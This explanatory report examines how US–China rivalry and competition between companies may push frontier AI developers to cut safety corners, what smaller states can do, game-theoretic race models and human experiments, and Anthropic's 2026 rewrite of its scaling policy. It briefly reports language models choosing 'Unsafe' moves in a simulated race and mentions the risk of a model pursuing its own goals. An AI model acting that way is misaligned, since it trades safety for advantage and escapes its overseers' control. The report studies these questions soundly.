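# Great-power rivalry, smaller states and the safety of frontier AI

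## The states, the developers and the question

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them, and the two governments treat the technology as a contest with each other. People who study AI safety worry that a developer that fears a foreign rival may spend less time looking for a model's dangers before releasing it. Race dynamics is the general term for this pressure on each competitor to accept more risk because another may get there first.

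Most countries host no frontier developer, but some of them have tried to influence the technology through laws, treaties, summits and testing institutes. The two questions are whether the rivalry between the United States and China makes frontier developers move faster and take less care, and whether states without such developers can shape expectations about safety by leading on accountability and human control.

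### The developers

The leading American developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal describes these three as the largest engines of AI innovation. Meta and Amazon also train large models. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

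Private money pays for most American AI work. Segal puts US private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Rival governments therefore have to work through firms, which in the American case the government neither owns nor mainly funds.

Leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private, while Chinese developers often publish theirs. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it, and the developer cannot recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

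### How far China trails

The American lead is widest in computing power, or compute. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the best of them. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye, who work with the research group Epoch AI, used satellite images of the cooling units to infer how much power the computers inside could draw, and Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips those were. They estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were in operation, equal in performance to some 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for such comparisons. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much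 computing power.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even at the top of that range Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow by about three-quarters by early 2028, which is too little to catch up.

National totals give a broader comparison than individual sites. Segal estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%. The gap in new production is wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. Epoch AI's researchers attribute much of the lag to US export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or models abroad. Spending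 also matters. Brookings, a Washington research institution, notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

The gap in models is far smaller, though its size depends on how it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The measure compares open models with closed ones rather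 than one country with another, but in this case the leading open model was Chinese and the leading closed model was American. Developers may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months in April, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). In July Moonshot introduced Kimi K3. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have disappeared. Within a week CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China’s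 Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models vary enough that it is easy to pick one to suit an argument. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3% in October. Percentages make the gap look small. The 93-day gap in Raschka's comparison corresponds to about 8% of the leader's score. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested a possible nine-month lag. About three months is the best figure for general ability in publicly available models as of December 2026, but it could be quite wrong for particular dangerous abilities.

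Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, gives two explanations for why Chinese models trail American ones by much less than Chinese chips do. Chinese developers have become more efficient with the compute they have, and US agencies have accused six of them of training on American models, a technique known as distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes in a report on Chinese models that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American systems, largely through distillation. The report is a political document written to make the case for countermeasures, but if it is right, part of China's position depends on access that American companies could restrict.

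### What smaller states have and lack

In this report, "smaller states" are all those that host no frontier developer, including some rich and populous ones. Smaller states with a large market, regional influence or a strong technical base are often called middle powers. The European Union is a group of smaller states acting together.

They lack scale. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites South Korean government figures for notable AI models in 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, whose models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. France has Mistral, which develops its own models but relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and Microsoft's money. The European Commission hopes its programme for very large AI data centres will attract about €30 billion in public and private funds, while five American companies may spend more than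 $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Even Japan's Noetra project, a national effort to build models for robots and factories, would run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to US government decisions.

Smaller states have things that developers want. European, Japanese and South Korean firms supply equipment and materials that every maker of advanced chips needs. The Gulf states offer energy and capital to companies looking for places to build (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Britain has testers good enough for the US government to work with. The European Union has a market that few companies would give up. Brookings says access to that market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but warns that regulation without independent capability amounts to "dependence management". People disagree about whether any of this lets a middle power influence how a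 developer handles a frontier model's dangers.

### Practice, accountability, control and norms

Safety practice is the testing, safeguards, delayed releases and incident reports a developer uses to find and reduce a model's dangers. Moonshot provided an example in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company measured its new model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights.

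Accountability means duties to assess, disclose and answer for harm, owed to a body that can impose consequences. Moonshot's trimming was voluntary, so it was safety practice without accountability. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess those models' risks, and the European Commission can fine providers that don't comply.

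Human control is the requirement that people be able to understand, direct and stop a system, especially when it uses force. One example would be a rule that an operator must be able to call off an autonomous weapon before it strikes.

A safety norm is a shared expectation about safe conduct, whether or not it is law, that actors either follow or feel obliged to give reasons for breaking. One example is the expectation that developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release. If a company skipped the tests and then published its reasons, it would break the norm, but its explanation would also confirm that the norm exists.

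### How state rivalry could reach a developer

The most obvious way rivalry could weaken AI safety is through regulation. A government that fears losing to a rival can decline to impose safety duties or repeal the ones it has. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, excerpted in CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, Vice President JD Vance promised to safeguard America's advantage in AI. Segal argues that keeping the lead requires rules that support innovation. A developer can still take care and keep testing when no law requires it, but nobody can then make it continue.

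Government contracts work more directly, because a military can reward a developer that drops its restrictions and punish one that keeps them. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Segal sees as an apparent attempt to punish it and intimidate other firms. This happened while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran, so the dispute is good evidence that a state will pressure a developer over human control, but weaker evidence that rivalry with China was the reason. In China, a policy of "military-civil fusion" speeds the flow of technologies such as AI to the armed forces.

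Secrecy could make frontier AI safer or less safe. Protecting a model from theft is a safety practice, and fear of Chinese state-backed hackers gives developers a reason to do more of it. But a developer that treats its models as national-security assets may also show less to outside testers and foreign institutes, which would leave fewer people able to notice a danger.

Export controls affect developers in both countries. Their purpose, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, is to limit the computing power that China can put into advanced AI. A Chinese developer with few chips has to choose between using them for training and using them for other work, including safety tests. A longer American lead might give American developers time to be careful, if they chose to use it that way. The controls can also restrict American companies directly. In June 2026 a US directive barred foreign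 nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time.

The remaining route is the developer's own reasoning. In an essay on the competition in 2028, Anthropic contrasts a world in which democracies hold a commanding lead with one in which China's Communist Party is competitive near the frontier, and urges tighter controls on chips and distillation. If a worse actor would otherwise win, slowing down can look irresponsible. Yet the same premise can support caution, since a large lead would allow a slowdown without letting that actor win. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to grow, so outsiders have trouble telling how much of the company's behaviour it explains.

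### Competition between companies

A developer could rush a model out for reasons unrelated to foreign governments. Even if China had no AI industry, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers, investors and staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) advised the US government that American developers are racing each other, and that any developer that pays for enough security to keep out top Chinese state-backed hackers risks falling behind. In that account, competition at home prevents the extra care that the foreign threat calls for.

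The two pressures overlap because Chinese developers are also commercial competitors. Axios reported that Kimi K3 outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one public leaderboard at 40% lower cost. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that K3's successor had scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another. The House Homeland Security Committee regards the spread of Chinese open-weight models as a deliberate state strategy, but it also finds that American firms adopt them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. An American developer that rushes out a cheaper model in reply is responding to price competition, whatever Beijing intended. State rivalry is the cause only if some decision traces back to a government's act or to a belief about which country should win.

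### The test

For both questions, the test is whether a developer or a leading state changed its conduct, and whether it would have done so anyway. Conduct means acts such as delaying a release, dropping a safeguard or opening a model to inspectors. Signing a declaration counts only once such an act follows.

Sometimes it is clear that a government caused a developer's decision. In June 2026, Anthropic received a government directive and switched off two models it had in service, and it is hard to think of a commercial reason for doing so. The cause of Moonshot's decision to reduce its model's hacking skills is less clear. Moonshot was about to publish weights it could never take back, so it had its own reasons to make them less useful to criminals. But the decision also came three months after Britain's institute and its American counterpart published their test of the previous Kimi model.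 That test may have influenced Moonshot, which would suggest that a smaller state can influence a Chinese developer. The order of events is consistent with both explanations.

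## What models and experiments say about racing and safety

Real cases, such as Moonshot's, seldom show why a developer took or refused a risk. Researchers have therefore studied races in simplified form, first with game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and more recently by paying people to race each other in experiments. This work can identify conditions under which developers gain by cutting corners. It is harder to determine whether the American and Chinese governments or their companies face those conditions.

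### Why a leader might cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then switches its system on. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

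Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d = 0.2. The leader wants to be as careful as possible without tempting the laggard to overtake. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − d, so overtaking is worth at most s − d. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s to the laggard, where s is the leader's chance of success and 1 − e is the value of that success to a rival. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as s − d is no larger than (1 − e) × s, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most d/e without tempting it.

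When enmity (e) is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without losing its lead, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. When e is 0.5, it can choose a level of 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%. It can be completely safe only if enmity drops to 0.2 or its lead grows as large as the enmity.

Everyone in this example understands the danger and takes it seriously. If the leader at e = 1 chose a safety level of 0.3, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.1, and the risk of disaster would be about 90%. The leader therefore takes a risk to keep a rival from winning with even less safety. By the same reasoning, slowing down looks irresponsible to a company that fears China.

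The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on a scale on which giving up all precautions is worth one full unit of capability, and nobody knows how to place real developers on that scale. For example, Chinese models trail American ones by about three months, but that lag cannot be converted into a value of d.

### When knowing more makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also compared three states of knowledge. In one, no team knows any capability, including its own, which is less odd than it sounds if nobody knows how hard the problem is. In another, each team knows only its own capability. In the last, everybody knows everything. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2:

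| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety. The strongest team always wins, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, a strong team also cuts corners if another strong team is close behind, and close races are more common than races in which every team is weak.

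This result doesn't always hold. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own strength and 67% when everything is public. Nearly every team knows it is weak, so it takes more risks, but public information shows some leading teams that they are far enough ahead to be careful. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when teams don't know even their own strength, but no government can arrange that.

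The row for five teams matters for the argument about companies. Two hostile states with one developer each would be in the top row. If one of those states has several developers that hate losing to one another as much as the two states do, the race belongs in the bottom row, and it would stay there even if the two governments made peace.

### Races between states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled the players as states and added luck. The higher score, which always wins in the older model, wins in theirs with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two scores and m is the race's "decisiveness". With a gap of 0.2, the leading state wins 55% of the time if m = 1 and 98% of the time if m = 20. When m is very large, luck no longer matters and the d/e rule applies again.

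Risk mostly rises with m, which is higher when luck matters less, because giving up safety then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. Luck also affects whether states are safer when they know each other's strength. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, this public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless m is above 6.

Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from how confident the researchers are. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The United States then spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. By this standard,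 companies that order data centres years ahead because they expect more computing power to yield better models behave like participants in a fairly decisive race.

Their other historical cases are less convincing. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This is good evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a programme, but much weaker evidence about safety, since a state can build many missiles quickly and still test them properly.

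In both models, a disaster is never worse than victory by a fully hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work), and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a safe victory is good, the expected loss from racing is 1.5 times the value of victory, and even a purely selfish state has reason to pause.

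When a catastrophe would do less harm, the outcome depends on how close the race is. Near parity, both states race because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than catastrophe. Under other conditions, both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but neither wants to be the only one that stops, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. In a third case, the leader pauses and the laggard keeps going, hoping to overtake. American opponents of a pause describe roughly this last case when they warn about China.

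Two of the paper's co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. This does not make the mathematics less sound. The paper's claim that a pause is becoming more plausible is weaker, because it relies heavily on open letters and opinion polls, while the model depends on how two governments rate the danger.

A wider lead makes the race safer in Armstrong's model, which seems to support export controls, but the effect may reverse between bitter enemies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that hostility is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. Where hostility is high, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of an earlier version of that work. Export controls meant to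 widen a country's lead could therefore increase the risk if they also make its rival more hostile.

### The chance of being found out

Developers make safety decisions repeatedly and can watch what others do in between. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a game in which players choose SAFE or UNSAFE work in every round. An UNSAFE player moves faster and saves the cost of precautions, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Others may also find out in any given round, in which case the player earns nothing for that round. Players tend to copy whoever has been doing well. One conditional strategy is to start SAFE and then repeat the other player's last move. Companies can adopt something similar. Anthropic's promise to pause, for example, has depended on its rivals' behaviour since 2026.

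In a short race with a very large prize, where UNSAFE work is 1.5 times as fast as SAFE work, two UNSAFE players finish sooner, so each earns 1.5 times as much per round if no setback occurs. At a setback risk of one-third, the gain and the loss cancel out, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. Above that risk, both would be better off if both were SAFE. But players who copy success settle on SAFE only when the risk exceeds 78%, because an UNSAFE player who meets a SAFE one takes the whole prize. Between these limits, they keep racing even though it leaves them worse off. If UNSAFE work is s times as fast, the limits are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), and adding more players widens the range between them.

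Neither formula includes the chance of being found out. In a short race, a detected player loses only one round's income, which is trivial next to the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher rule, under which a detected player loses its income in all later rounds too, but it made no difference in short races. Detection does deter players in long races, where most of their payoff comes from income earned along the way.

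Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should leave UNSAFE players alone when the risk of a setback is below one-third, because speed makes all the players richer. This calculation leaves out smaller states, which would bear part of the damage from a failed frontier system without having had a chance at the prize. Including them would lower the one-third limit.

### The 2026 experiment with people

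Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested a version of the game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each person played a company racing one anonymous opponent. After every round, both players saw what the other had chosen and how far each had got.

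A Safe choice moved a player 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest received 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split them. Only winners who had played Unsafe could then lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

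These rules made an occasional Unsafe move attractive even in the 90% group. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize and carries only a 10% risk of a setback. A player who makes that move can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying Safe and splitting the prize. If both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7.

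Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected each person's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict that person's choices. Instead, the rate of Unsafe play was 56% in both groups, and appetite for risk did not predict people's choices.

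The researchers added the 10% group after the early results did not match their model. Its members played Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between the groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for the players' backgrounds. The groups also played at different times, and their members had quite different backgrounds. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

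The paper's main claims come from exploratory analysis, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. The clearest pattern is that people tended to answer an Unsafe move with one of their own. The coefficient is 0.607, so an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. If a player in an average position had just played Safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that chance rose to about 65%.

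That figure may be too high, because some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both people played Unsafe often throughout. A regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered for the question about risk appetite accounts for this by giving each pair its own baseline. In that regression, the coefficient is 0.282, which multiplies the odds by 1.3, and it narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

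The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. In the fullest regression, after a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player is ahead lowers the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's opening move, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant. In simpler regressions that don't include interactions between position and previous moves, the coefficient is slightly positive. Players who were ahead and had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, a little more likely to choose it again.

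A more basic limit is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so the racers can't be compared with people developing alone. The experiment suggests how people behave once they are in a race, but it cannot show that racing makes them less careful, which is the claim that matters most for frontier AI.

### The same game with language models

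*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) gave the game to seven language models. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors. The team first reanalysed the human data and got 0.606, compared with 0.607 in the original. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the result on a new sample of people.

The models differed widely in how often they played Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three Gemini models from Google between 73% and 83%. The human players did so 56% of the time. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people barely responded to this difference. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for the human players, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of the player's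 next one. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was its position in the race.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not one of the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but could work out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and an expected payoff 17% of the time. A sensible-looking series of moves is therefore poor evidence of strategy. Changing a model's instructions to say that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a risk-averse one raised its Unsafe rate by between 50 and 98 percentage points.

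Such models could not safely stand in for governments in a simulated crisis, because the prompt can decide the result. The comparison is more useful as a check on theory. Fernández Domingos and Han had modelled their game as an evolutionary process in which successful strategies spread. Pham and colleagues report that, at its main setting, the evolutionary model predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk, while people played Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The evolutionary model comes close to the human figures only with settings that add a lot of random behaviour, so knowing the payoffs of a race is not enough to predict what the racers will do.

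### From players to states

The largest difference between the experiment and a race between states is who can be harmed. In the experiment, only a winner who had taken risks could suffer a setback. A frontier AI catastrophe could also harm the loser and countries that never raced.

Sharing the harm from a disaster does not necessarily make racers more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when the losing state's work can also cause the disaster, both states take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with the other. Han and colleagues likewise found that in long races, spreading the harm among the players makes risk more attractive to each. Roussel and colleagues find that a shared catastrophe produces restraint when they assume the harm is enormous. Even a government that believed the harm would be that large might hesitate to stop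 alone.

Unlike the participants, states can also talk to each other. If mistrust is the only obstacle, talking could be enough to get both sides to pause, and an arrangement such as the US–China channel for AI incidents might help. But promises make no difference if each side would rather race whatever the other does.

Participants saw every move their opponent made, but governments don't know which tests a foreign developer skipped, so they respond to what they suspect. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. If states copy each other's risks, as the participants seemed to, they may take risks because they wrongly believe a rival has taken them.

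Inspection also requires trust. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of them, a 2024 study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, Jeffrey Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical work that could expose secrets. A state that opens its AI laboratories for safety reasons may also reveal how advanced its work is, the kind of information that is dangerous in a close and hostile race.

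Finally, Hatz describes a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power deters the other from seeking dominance by being able to attack its AI infrastructure. Such a threat might make racing pointless or start a war, but none of the race models above includes an option to attack.

### What an outside state could change

None of these models includes a third state as a player. Each does contain quantities that somebody outside the race might influence.

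| Quantity | Effect in the models | What an outside state could try |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity | Lower enmity lets the leader take more care | Host talks or broker joint projects |
| Information about capabilities | Reduces risk if it reveals a wide gap, increases it if it reveals a close race | Test models and decide what to publish |
| Information about dangers | Helps defenders, but may tell a rival that a developer has advanced | Receive warnings in confidence |
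| Chance and cost of being found out | Deters if the penalty is large compared with the prize | Inspect, fine or close a market |
| Value of coming first | A smaller advantage makes a joint pause easier | Buy from more than one supplier |
| Size of the lead | A wider lead helps when hostility is low and may hurt when it is high | Restrict sales of chip-making equipment |
| Believed cost of a catastrophe | A higher cost makes a pause serve each state's own interest | Pay for research on the dangers and publish it |

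Of the factors that affect a race, smaller states can most easily change what the rivals know about each other's capabilities. They can test models with public weights, including many Chinese models, without anyone's permission. The British and American test of Kimi K3 found it far behind the best American models at hacking. In Armstrong's model, a leader who learns that the gap is wide can take more care. A test that found the two sides level would have the opposite effect, and a testing institute can't know in advance which result it will get.

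*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous AI capability and decides whether to publish a warning. Publishing lets defenders fix the weakness, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own work. In the model, the most advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if a rival speeds up. Paying laboratories for warnings produces more of them but, for some parameter values, also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one.

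Ding finds that a confidential channel alongside public warnings makes each public warning less likely to prompt a rival to speed up. A testing institute in a country with no frontier developer could plausibly run such a channel, since it would have no AI model of its own to rush. Ding's model also gives a reason not to suppress public warnings: if a laboratory's only motive is to prevent an accident that would harm the laboratory itself, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even when the rival speeds up. These results are theoretical. Ding uses the example of Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that found serious flaws in widely used software, but says that public records cannot establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

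Enmity is harder to influence from outside, because the rivals have to want the result. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that could hold without an enforcer, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of dominance are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A third country could host the negotiations and perhaps check compliance, but only the leader can supply the discoveries.

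Smaller states with large markets have more influence over the penalty a developer faces if it is caught cutting corners on safety. The threat of losing European customers should worry a developer that depends on sales. But Han and colleagues' results suggest that the threat would fail against a developer convinced that a decisive breakthrough is a year or two away, because it would have much less reason to care about losing those customers.

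## Anthropic's 2026 change to its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, mainly because it could not count on other developers to do the same. The company has published each version of the policy and its reasons for the change, so outsiders can check how competition affected this promise and whether the competitors Anthropic had in mind were foreign.

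### The promise

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's frontier safety framework, a published statement of which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund count eleven others that have since published their own, some after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

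Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Its model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

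The company would test for the next level's abilities every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to give warning while the model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level, so that it could not pass that level between tests. After a warning, training could continue only if the next level's protections against theft were ready. If they were not, Anthropic would pause, check for a false alarm and, if the danger was real, resume only once the protections were in place. It also promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

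At first, Anthropic said in a footnote that it would ignore the dangers of other companies' models when it measured the danger of its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an extreme emergency in which "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

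### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, in version 2.0 of the policy. It wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, and so put the world at serious risk. It argued that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", reasoning it had rejected a year earlier. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

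OpenAI announced a similar clause in April 2025, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements under certain conditions, which TechCrunch quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed. It would also publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI's management makes the final decisions on safeguards, according to The Decoder. The condition about overall risk may be easier to meet than it looks, because a second unsafe model adds less danger once a rival's is on the market.

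Google DeepMind's condition is looser. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that Google's own adoption of them might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. Google could therefore do less than it recommends even if no one had released a dangerous model.

None of these clauses mentions a country. A careless company in California could trigger any of them as easily as one in China.

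### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates the safety measures it plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry and will not promise to follow alone. It kept the level 3 protections it had activated in May 2025. But it now only recommends security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, which the old policy would have required for more dangerous models.

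Anthropic also dropped a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said it was becoming harder to be confident of that.

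Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite reversed Anthropic's default. The company used to start from strong safeguards for future models, which it could weaken if rivals had none. It now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports also cover models that it uses only internally, if they add significant risk. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because other companies are creating the same risk, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and explain the benefits of doing so. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on the policy, must then approve the report. A report must be independently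 reviewed if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to demand a review of any report.

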